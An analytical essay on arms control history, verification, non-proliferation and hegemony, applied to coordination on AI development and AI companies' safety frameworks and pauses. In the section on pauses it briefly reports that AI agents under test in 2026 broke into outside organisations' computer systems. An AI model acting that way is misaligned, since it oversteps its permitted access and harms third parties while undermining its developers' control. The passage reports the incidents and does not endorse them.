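Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could easily follow the building of a battleship, which took years. But conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could turn to military work quickly, so a limit on armies or air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused them because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspectors would discover the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it.

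Better inspection methods can make a deal possible. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities at any time and in any place, but later decided it couldn't accept such inspections of its own facilities. Negotiators found a narrower method for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. A sensor at a missile factory would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

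According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. But they chose the cases, and in each one governments had other reasons for distrust, so the figure doesn't measure how often fear of inspectors prevented a deal.

### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later studied why states manage to limit some weapons and not others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), they ask how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely if the two uses look alike, and they will see many things unrelated to the inspection if the technology is widely used.

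| | Few uses | Uses almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements | Warships, aircraft and tanks: agreements, with limited inspection or none |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear and chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, modern drones, satellites since 1970 and modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

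Talks on anti-satellite weapons provide a good test, because the United States and the Soviet Union were reaching agreements on missiles at the same time. In 1967 the two countries had promised not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and American officials were confident they could recognise a Soviet bomb there. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The two governments signed an agreement on missiles in June 1979, but three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to check a ban could reveal too much about American satellites.

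The two studies disagree about why the superpowers could limit long-range missiles in 1972 after failing to do so in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that military missiles and space rockets had used the same kind of launch pad until the Soviet Union began putting its missiles in underground silos. Both explanations may be right, since a silo helps distinguish a missile from a space rocket only if the other side can see the silo.

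Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies in 29 episodes and found strong support for their theory in 23, moderate support in one and no evidence either way in five. No episode contradicted it, perhaps partly because they judged both the technologies and the outcomes themselves. They expect AI to fall in the bottom right of the table, where agreements fail, because military AI will look much like civilian AI. That similarity matters less for a limit on the largest AI systems, which would apply to civilian and military developers alike, but governments would still need a way to check compliance.

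### What happened after states cheated

The main treaties differ in who looks for breaches and who responds to them:

| Treaty | Who checks | Who can punish | What followed a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | International inspectors | UN Security Council; in practice also individual powers | North Korea left and built bombs; Iran faced sanctions and air strikes |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | National intelligence agencies only | UN Security Council | The Soviet programme continued for about two decades |
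| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | International inspectors | Other members and the Security Council | Syria suffered air strikes and lost its vote |
| US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties (from 1972) | Satellites, and later each other's inspectors | The other party | The offender backed down in one case; the treaty collapsed in another |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its members to acquire nuclear weapons, except for the five that already had them, which promised to pursue disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe think states accepted these inspections because nuclear plants are few and isolated, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's defences. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also thought Moscow would have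 less reason to attack if it could check that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has succeeded in producing nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections, and that only North Korea has left. North Korea secretly separated plutonium while a member, and inspectors found discrepancies in its accounts in 1992. It expelled inspectors in 2002, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other countries imposed sanctions, but none was willing to fight a war to disarm it.

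In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran, which denies that it wants a bomb, had broken its inspection obligations. Israel, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, attacked Iran the next day, and the United States soon joined in. A second war began in February 2026. The Security Council authorised neither war. Iran's 2015 agreement with the great powers had given inspectors much easier access to reactors and enrichment plants than to military bases. Coe and Vaynman explain that visits to the bases could have given the United States targets for a later war. The attacks may make other governments even more reluctant to open military sites to inspectors.

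The wars also dominated the treaty's review conference in New York, which ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third review conference in a row to do so. According to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence forbidding Iran ever to seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and wanted the conference to condemn the attacks on its inspected sites. Delegates then tried to save some improvements to the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked those too (Chatham House, *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, 2026).

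The five recognised nuclear powers did cooperate to remove specific disarmament commitments from the conference's draft outcome document. The cuts included passages on no first use and on a successor to the last US–Russian arms treaty, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The Non-Proliferation Treaty still binds its 191 parties, and no member left after the failures of 2015 and 2022, so a third failure doesn't mean states are about to start building nuclear weapons. But it adds to the complaint from countries without nuclear weapons that only their half of the bargain is enforced. The next conference is due in 2031.

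The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, many of them in institutes that looked civilian. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the programme's size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed in 1992.

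Nobody punished the Soviet Union for this. Members can take a complaint to the Security Council, but Moscow had a veto there. Negotiators later spent years on a plan for inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of its companies and its biodefence programme.

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections, though chemical companies pressed for limits on what inspectors could see. By July 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some, and investigators later concluded that its forces had continued to use sarin and chlorine.

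In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the joint UN investigation into chemical attacks in Syria. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base that year, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's vote. None of these measures forced President Bashar al-Assad to give up his remaining chemical weapons. His successors invited the inspectors in after he fell from power in December 2024. International inspectors could establish what had happened, but a great power could shield its ally from a collective penalty.

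If the United States or Russia broke an arms control treaty, the other could respond only by arming, withholding its own cooperation or leaving the treaty. This was sometimes enough to end a breach. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defence did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. A radar that size takes years to build and can't be hidden, so the Americans had time to object before it was working.

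The INF Treaty, by contrast, ended over an alleged violation. Its inspections had stopped in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. Withdrawal punished Russia by removing the limits on American missiles, but it also removed the limits on Russia's. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that is sceptical of arms control, complains that the United States tends to keep to agreements long after its opponents have stopped, which fits the five years between the accusation and the withdrawal.

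Wolfsthal's *Why Arms Control?* (2020) takes the opposite view, that verified treaties arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 now. But the Cold War ended during that time, and the United States and Russia would probably have made some of the cuts without a treaty.

### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. American officials thought Russia stayed close to those limits. Each side can count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, which may be why the limits outlasted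 the inspections.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered the previous September to observe the main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said that this "sounds like a good idea to me" but apparently did not reply before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. On the day the treaty expired, he called instead for a new, modernised one. His administration wants China to take part. China replied at the review conference in April that the United States was trying to shift its responsibility onto others.

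That left the two countries without binding limits for the first time in decades and without active negotiations on new ones, the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) reported that month. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* gave a somewhat more hopeful account, citing reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking, but said both seemed ready to deploy more weapons. Trump has also threatened to resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis", and American officials have accused China of conducting a secret test in 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*.

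Even if both sides had accepted Russia's offer, there would have been no inspections. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms negotiator, considers such an arrangement largely symbolic but thinks it could make each side's plans slightly more predictable, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*

Warhead limits in the thousands can tolerate some cheating, because fifty hidden warheads would hardly change the balance between Russia and the United States. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of zero needs much closer monitoring, since even a few hidden weapons would then matter a great deal. A ban on building superintelligence would be a limit of zero, so the successes of US–Russian arms control are weaker evidence for such a ban than for a cap on something countable, such as chips.

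### Whether treaties change what states do

Few members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have tried to build a bomb, but that alone doesn't show that the treaty held the others back. Suppose a hundred countries could join a treaty that has no effect. Eighty have no interest in nuclear weapons, and they all join. The other twenty are interested, and each has a 10 percent chance per year of starting a weapons programme. Ten of these twenty join and ten stay out. Members will then start programmes at a rate of about 1 percent a year and non-members at 10 percent, so the useless treaty will appear to have cut the rate by about nine tenths.

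Thirteen earlier statistical studies had looked for an effect of the treaty. Six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with the problem of willing joiners:

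1. They treated each country in each year as a separate case.
2. From what they could observe about a country, they estimated how likely it was to have ratified the treaty.
3. They matched cases inside the treaty with similar cases outside it, so that a country eager to join was not compared with one that never would.
4. They then compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons.

Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that a country's chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and 1.14 percent inside it. This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty works. However, their method, which matches similar countries inside and outside the treaty, can account only for differences that researchers can measure, and a government that secretly wants a bomb tries to hide that. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference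 would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS still thinks the question may be impossible to settle with statistics, because nobody can assign countries to a treaty at random.

The hidden difference could also lead a simple comparison to understate the treaty's effect. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control* lists international pressure among the main explanations for joining. If great powers pressed hardest on the countries they most suspected, some members would have been unusually tempted to seek nuclear weapons. A treaty that a peaceful government signed may also restrain a more ambitious successor, because expelling the inspectors would reveal the successor's plans.

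Even if Fuhrmann and Lupu are right, they measured the effect of the whole arrangement, including sanctions, alliances and the threat of force, and a powerful state supplied much of that. We therefore can't infer from their result how well the treaty would have worked among equals.

### Whether strong defences make inspection easier to accept

If states refuse inspectors because they fear exposure, Buterin's defensive technologies might help, because a well-defended state has less to lose when a rival learns its secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's model, strong defences would also make a secret weapon less valuable, so inspectors could miss more. In the earlier example with a 20 percent chance of success, cutting the weapon's value from 50 to 25 lowers the share of attempts that the other side must catch from seven eighths to a quarter.

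Some of the history suggests that better-defended countries would have fewer weaknesses to hide from inspectors. Britain refused inspectors between the wars because its defences were weak, and the United States feared that Japan would learn too much about its defences in the Philippines. Saddam's Iraq fits less well, because he feared a coup, which air defences would not have stopped. Some defences also create new secrets. An attacker who knows how a radar works may be able to evade it, and in 2001 the United States wanted to protect biodefence, among other programmes, from inspectors. Other defences, such as air filters, work just as well when everyone knows about them.

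Missile defence creates a further difficulty because it can look like preparation for an attack. Suppose two powers have 1,000 warheads each, and one of them builds interceptors that can stop 100. The interceptors are nearly useless against an attack by all 1,000. But if their owner strikes first and destroys 900 of the other side's warheads, they could stop the remaining 100. The other side therefore has reason to build more warheads, or to fire early in a crisis.

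Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972. It limited each country to two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and they later cut this to one site. Each country checked the other's compliance with satellites, without inspectors. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the Nixon administration used the treaty to pursue disarmament, stability and an advantage over the Soviet Union at the same time. The treaty is therefore only partial evidence that governments feared defences, since each side also wanted to limit whatever the other did well.

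The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, saying that it needed protection from smaller hostile states. When President Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons in 2018, he called them a response to that decision. Russia and China made similar complaints in 2025 about Golden Dome, Trump's plan for a missile shield over the whole United States. These complaints may be partly an excuse for weapons they wanted anyway. Russia still signed New START in 2010, after the ABM Treaty had ended, so limited missile defences did not rule out further agreements.

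Buterin's biological defences could alarm rivals in the same way as a missile shield if a government kept them to itself. For example, a secret stock of vaccine against an engineered virus would protect a country that meant to release the virus. Sharing the defence removes this danger, but rivals may not believe a promise to share it later. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, President Reagan offered to share his planned missile shield with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take the offer seriously, because the Americans wouldn't even share equipment for dairies.

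## Whether past cooperation depended on a dominant state

The United States pushed for the ozone treaty, took part in most of the arms control agreements and threatened or bombed some of the countries that broke them. If other countries cooperated mainly because the strongest one wanted them to, their record is weak evidence of how countries would behave in a world where no state can compel all the others.

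### The Depression and the missing leader

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger made the classic case for a leader. In a slump, each country tries to protect itself by taxing imports, devaluing its currency or calling in loans, and each of these steps makes the slump worse abroad. Kindleberger thought some country had to keep buying other countries' goods, keep lending abroad when private lenders pulled out, and supply cash to banks in a panic.

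In his account, Britain had done this before 1914. By 1929 it was too weak, and the United States was strong enough but unwilling. Congress raised tariffs in 1930, and other countries retaliated. When Austria's largest bank failed in May 1931, nobody lent enough to stop the panic. It spread to Germany and then to Britain, which left the gold standard that September.

Political scientists developed this into *hegemonic stability theory*, which holds that an open and stable world economy needs one dominant state and decays as that state declines. The theory generalises from two cases, Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States in the twentieth, and the British case is doubtful. Keohane (1982) noted in *The demand for international regimes* that researchers were already questioning whether Britain had been a hegemon in any meaningful sense. When the London bank Barings nearly failed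 in 1890, the Bank of England had to borrow gold from France and Russia. The disaster of 1931 could therefore have happened either because the world lacked a leader or because the main central banks had stopped helping one another.

### What institutions can do after a hegemon declines

The political scientist Robert Keohane accepted that dominant states often help to set up international rules. But Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, argued that rules are easier to maintain than to create, so they can outlast the power that built them. He gave several reasons why selfish governments would keep to them:

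- Bargaining becomes cheaper, because governments don't have to settle the principles and procedures again for every dispute.
- Officials who meet regularly learn what their counterparts are likely to do, and sometimes see one another's confidential documents.
- Breaking one rule can cost a government something elsewhere. If it illegally limits imports of nuts and bolts, its semiconductor makers may lose customers abroad.
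- A government known for breaking promises gets worse terms in its next agreement.

Keohane put less faith in formal retaliation. When he wrote, members of the world trade agreement had used its retaliation provisions only once, and ineffectively. The steel dispute of 2002–03 is better evidence for enforcement without a hegemon, because the dominant state backed down.

His main evidence was that the trade agreement and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) kept working in the 1970s, while American economic dominance declined. A sudden crisis also pushed governments to create the International Energy Agency, whose members promise to share oil in an emergency. But the period was a weak test of cooperation without a dominant state, because the United States had proposed the agency and still protected most of the countries concerned from the Soviet Union.

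Two parts of Keohane's argument apply poorly to AI. Few international rules for AI exist, so the powers would have to create them, which is the hard part. He also cites a warning that concern for reputation restrains a government only if it can't act in secret and others can still retaliate effectively. A hidden project that might bring permanent dominance would meet neither condition.

### A few states instead of one

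Keohane pointed out that a few large states can also do a hegemon's work if they watch one another and respond to cheating. The political scientist Duncan Snidal developed this idea in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985). He objected that the theory assumes states can't act collectively, which is the point in dispute.

Suppose an emergency fund costs 30 a year and brings the world benefits of 100, divided according to the size of each economy. A state with 40 percent of the world economy would gain 40, so it would pay for the fund alone. If its share fell to 20 percent, it would gain only 20 and wouldn't pay for the fund alone. But it could split the cost with another state of the same size, and each would pay 15 to gain 20. Neither could leave the other to pay for it all, because the other wouldn't pay 30 to gain 20.

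Adding a third state of that size lowers the cost to each but makes the deal less secure. Any two of the three can now support the fund, so each would prefer to stay out and collect 20 without paying. Small groups are therefore most stable when they need every member. An agreement among the leading AI developers would need every member, since one reckless developer could ruin it. But a developer that left might also gain far more than it would by free riding.

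Snidal also separated two versions of the theory that its supporters had run together. In one, a benevolent hegemon provides the shared good itself and smaller states benefit without contributing, while in the other, a coercive hegemon makes them contribute. He concluded that a hegemon's decline can leave the world better off, with the gains shared more fairly. He also argued that cooperation can survive such a decline. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, found his argument for this claim ill-founded but supported the claim with a different model.

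*Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (Gowa 1989) recounts that critics also questioned whether the benefits of economic cooperation are public goods. Only IMF members can borrow from the IMF, for example, and a group that can limit benefits to its members can reward countries for joining even without a hegemon. This is less help in preventing an AI catastrophe, because an agreement that worked would protect countries that refused to sign it as much as those that signed.

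The ozone treaty fits the benevolent version fairly well. The US government estimated that the country would gain hugely from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so it had reason to lead. But the threat of a trade ban discouraged countries from staying out, and the members applied that ban together.

### Who kept nuclear weapons from spreading

The idea of a non-proliferation treaty came from Ireland and others, who had called for one since the 1950s, rather than from a superpower (Gibbons 2021). The United States and the Soviet Union began drafting it only in the mid-1960s. In the 1950s they had competed to share nuclear technology with allies such as France and China, according to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019). Soon afterwards they helped create the International Atomic Energy Agency to put safeguards on such assistance.

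Coe and Vaynman, whose later work explains why states refuse inspectors, offered a theory of how the superpowers then made the treaty work. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine two older views, that the treaty was a fair bargain and that it was a cartel of the strong:

1. Most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers, and would hold back if others did.
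2. A few wanted the bomb anyway. If they got it, their neighbours would want it too.
3. The superpowers could stop those few by threats and pressure, but only if they worked together. Otherwise each would bear the cost of disciplining its allies while its rival took advantage.
4. They could afford this because there were only a few states to stop.

To illustrate the last step with invented numbers, suppose stopping one determined state takes 10 units of effort, and the treaty is worth 100 units to the superpowers together. They would stop eight states but not thirty. The voluntary bargain and the coercion therefore depended on each other. Coe and Vaynman found support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it.

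They think the superpowers changed course after seeing how independently France and China behaved once they began building their own bombs. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagreed in his review for *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), edited by Thomas Maddux and Diane Labrosse. He thought the main cause was that Soviet missiles could now hit the United States, which made both sides want a stable Europe. He also thought Moscow worried far more about West Germany than about China. In either case, the two governments cooperated because each saw a danger to itself.

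Security guarantees also reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2010), each superpower protected many countries without nuclear weapons, and those countries could do without their own if they trusted the superpower to defend them. A protector can also discourage weapons programs by threatening to leave. In 1976, South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium after American officials warned that the deal would endanger the alliance.

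The fullest case for American leadership is Rebecca Davis Gibbons's book *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022). She examined how the United States used requests from officials, personal appeals by leaders, rewards and threats to bring countries into the treaty and its later additions. Japan ratified after the United States and Canada hinted that its supplies of nuclear technology were at risk. Cuba joined in late 2002 after refusing for over thirty years, at a time when the United States was preparing to invade Iraq and accusing Cuba of having a biological weapons programme.

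Gibbons and four reviewers debated the book in *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024). One reviewer, Tom Sauer, saw no clear evidence that fear of attack had swayed Cuba. Gibbons replied that governments almost never admit to giving in to an adversary. That is true, but her argument still relies largely on the timing.

A better test would be whether the treaty suffered when American presidents lost interest. Nicholas Miller found Gibbons's case otherwise compelling but said she had not shown that it did. Gibbons answered that Japan might have ratified sooner if Richard Nixon had pressed it, and that other countries were watching Japan. Her answer is plausible, but it suggests that weak American leadership delayed the treaty's growth more than it endangered the treaty.

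The clearest American success came in 1995, when members had to decide whether to extend the treaty beyond its original 25 years. *A subtle call to greatness* says the American delegation outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's states to make the treaty permanent without conditions. The delegation persuaded South Africa, for example, not to back Indonesia's demand that the nuclear powers ban testing in return. But Michal Onderco, another reviewer, argued that the United States would have struggled without the European Union's help, and Gibbons agreed.

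She also broadened her claim in the debate, saying that the treaty needs a powerful backer, though not necessarily the United States. *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* is therefore good evidence that great-power pressure brought countries into the treaty, but weaker evidence that only a single dominant state could have applied that pressure.

Powerful states also enforced rules selectively. President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being", because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union. In 2003 American leaders used the danger of Iraqi weapons to justify a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people, but Iraq did not have the weapons they described. A hegemon enforcing AI safety would probably also excuse its allies and sometimes attack on bad information.

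Non-proliferation is therefore a better example of two rivals cooperating than of dispersed powers managing by themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the treaty only a few years after the Cuban Missile Crisis nearly led them to war, and neither could compel the other. Most countries refrained from building nuclear weapons partly by choice, but they could also count on stronger countries to restrain their neighbours.

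### The United States and China as a group of two

The United States and China might restrict access to AI technology as the superpowers did with nuclear technology. They lead the field, so a reckless developer would have few other places to go if both refused to supply it with advanced chips and models. Gheorghe (2019) explains in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that without a cartel among suppliers, more of them enter the market and compete for buyers. Both countries would therefore have to refuse, because if just one withheld AI technology, companies in the other could take its customers.

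China may not want such a cartel. Julia Macdonald, reviewing Coe and Vaynman's theory, asked whether China would want to work with the United States as the Soviet Union did, even on nuclear weapons. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, warns that growing competition between the great powers is weakening the cooperation that sustained the nuclear system. Chinese companies also publish the weights of powerful AI models, which anyone can copy, so a cartel would have to restrict publication as well as exports. And as AI gets cheaper, more countries and companies will be able to build dangerous systems, until the two powers can no longer afford to stop them all.

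The nuclear comparison has a larger weakness. The superpowers agreed that other countries should not have nuclear weapons, while continuing to build their own. With AI, the danger of losing control is greatest in the leading countries' own laboratories, so a rule that bound only other countries would not address most of that danger. The United States and China would also have to restrain themselves, and the better precedents for that are the missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which have a more mixed record.

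If the two powers did agree, they would be cooperating without a hegemon, since neither could force the other to comply. But other states would be ruled by what *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* calls a "group hegemon". France or India would have no more say than under a single dominant state, except that it could sometimes play one power off against the other.

Such a deal might satisfy Bostrom, who asks only for a reliable way to solve the most dangerous coordination problems. Buterin would have more reason to object, because two governments that police the world could easily agree to exempt their own armies. Keohane warned that international rules are not good just because they benefit their makers, and that some exist to burden outsiders. Outsiders would still gain if the rules prevented a catastrophe, so they might reasonably prefer an unfair agreement to none.

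Waiting for a new hegemon would be more dangerous. Keohane observed that hegemonies have usually arisen only after major wars, as Britain's did after 1815 and America's after 1945. He assumed that another world war would be too destructive to leave any state dominant.

### Whether a world system of governance is coming

Some writers think the world will eventually get a common authority. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) defend the view that the risk of human extinction is unusually high now but will fall permanently if people survive the next few centuries. They expect it to fall because several theories of international relations predict a "world system of governance", meaning global institutions that greatly reduce war, settle disputes with an authority people accept, and make cooperation much easier.

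| Theory | What brings states together | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Realism: states mainly seek to survive | Nuclear weapons leave every state vulnerable | A world empire, or shared control of the weapons without a world state |
| Constructivism: ideas and identities shape what states want | Peoples want lasting recognition as equals, which only a common authority can guarantee | A world state with a monopoly of force |
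| Liberalism: trade, institutions and democracy shape what states do | War becomes too costly, and democracies trust one another | A close union of states, like the European Union |

These theories agree less than they may appear to in the table. The constructivist Alexander Wendt thinks anything short of a world state will eventually break down. If he is right, the liberals' union won't last. The realist Daniel Deudney rejects a single world state and wants several separate authorities to control the most destructive weapons, which is closer to Buterin's three signatures than to a singleton. The three forecasts are incompatible, so we can't count their combined support as support for any one of them.

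Jebari and Adler also define their system partly by its success in reducing war and helping states cooperate. A system that did this would almost certainly make people safer, but none of the theories shows that the institutions states actually build will have those effects. Keohane's work offers doubtful support for their view, because he described international institutions as sources of information that make bargains easier to reach, and explicitly contrasted this with seeing them as something like a government.

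Jebari and Adler use two trends to estimate when the system might arrive: growing world trade and stronger institutions. Trade rose from about 25 percent of world output in 1972 to 63 percent in 2022, but most of that growth came before 2008, when the share had already reached about 61 percent. Their examples of stronger institutions include the International Criminal Court and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. But the United States, China and Russia, the states that a world system would most need to include, all remain outside the court, and the United States has never ratified the convention.

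Defensive technology could also make a world system less likely. In the realist argument, states give up independence because they can no longer protect themselves. Good defences would weaken that motive. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that no state can dominate the whole world because armies have trouble crossing oceans. Jebari and Adler answer that drones, satellites and cyberattacks make distance less of an obstacle. In a defended world, though, most such attacks would fail.

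Even if Wendt is right that a world state will form, it would probably come too late to manage the arrival of superintelligence. He guesses that it will take about 200 years. At a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one for that long is 13 percent.

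## How AI companies and governments have coordinated since 2023

Since 2023, companies and governments have tried to manage AI with published promises, national laws and talks. The companies' experience is an imperfect test of coordination without an enforcer, because each company has a government that could compel it. It is still a partial test, because for most of the period those governments let the companies write their own rules.

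### Safety frameworks

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. No leading laboratory stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter, and in July he announced his own AI company, xAI.

That September, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out dangerous abilities to test for, such as giving real help to somebody building a biological weapon, and the safeguards that a model with those abilities would need. Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks too, and not to develop or deploy a model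 if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set.

AI companies' safety frameworks spread quickly without anybody to enforce them. Each company set its own limits, ran most of its own tests and decided whether it had passed. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in September 2026 that the frameworks had been good for their time but dealt with the release of finished models and missed what happens during development, as Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reports.

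The promises also had exceptions. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* cites Anthropic's position that a developer could lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same capability threshold without those safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

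Anthropic's change follows from Bostrom's dilemma about giving up the lead. But if two rivals each promise to pause only when they are well ahead, they will never pause together, because they can't both be ahead. When they are level, neither has to pause, so the promise fails in a close race, when developers have the strongest reason to cut corners.

A promise to pause if everyone else does would work between equals. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, says Anthropic made such a promise in June and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse.

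### Pauses and the call to slow down

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into outside organisations' computer systems, and both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training in August and a hold on its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", according to its *People must remain in control of the future*. The public knows about these pauses mainly from the companies' own statements.

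In an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of the leading laboratories also asked for the ability to slow AI development, which is a smaller request than asking to slow it now. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the best-known researchers signed at a much higher rate than the workforce as a whole.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the break-ins had shown what badly behaved agents might do with greater abilities. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed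 three steps:

1. Every leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

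Rivals responded within days. Altman agreed and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed the call but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities in this way could make joint restraint harder to sustain, as hidden capabilities do in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

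Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the slowdown on condition that a handful of organisations didn't control it. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia preferred to leave safety to each company. He said a company shouldn't release a product it isn't confident in (ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*), but that advice doesn't cover an agent that does damage before its release.

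American competition law complicates the second step, because rivals who agree to hold back a product may be forming an illegal cartel. OpenAI had asked lawmakers whether a joint pause would break the law, Infobae reports, citing Wired. Amodei wanted the government's help with this problem. Altman replied that companies could start earning trust without waiting for an exemption or a new law, and that they would need the government mainly for international coordination.

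Some critics think the purpose is to create a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies while established ones could afford it. Amodei's later proposals partly address this objection, because they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A start-up would still face the full burden once it got close.

### Letting outsiders in

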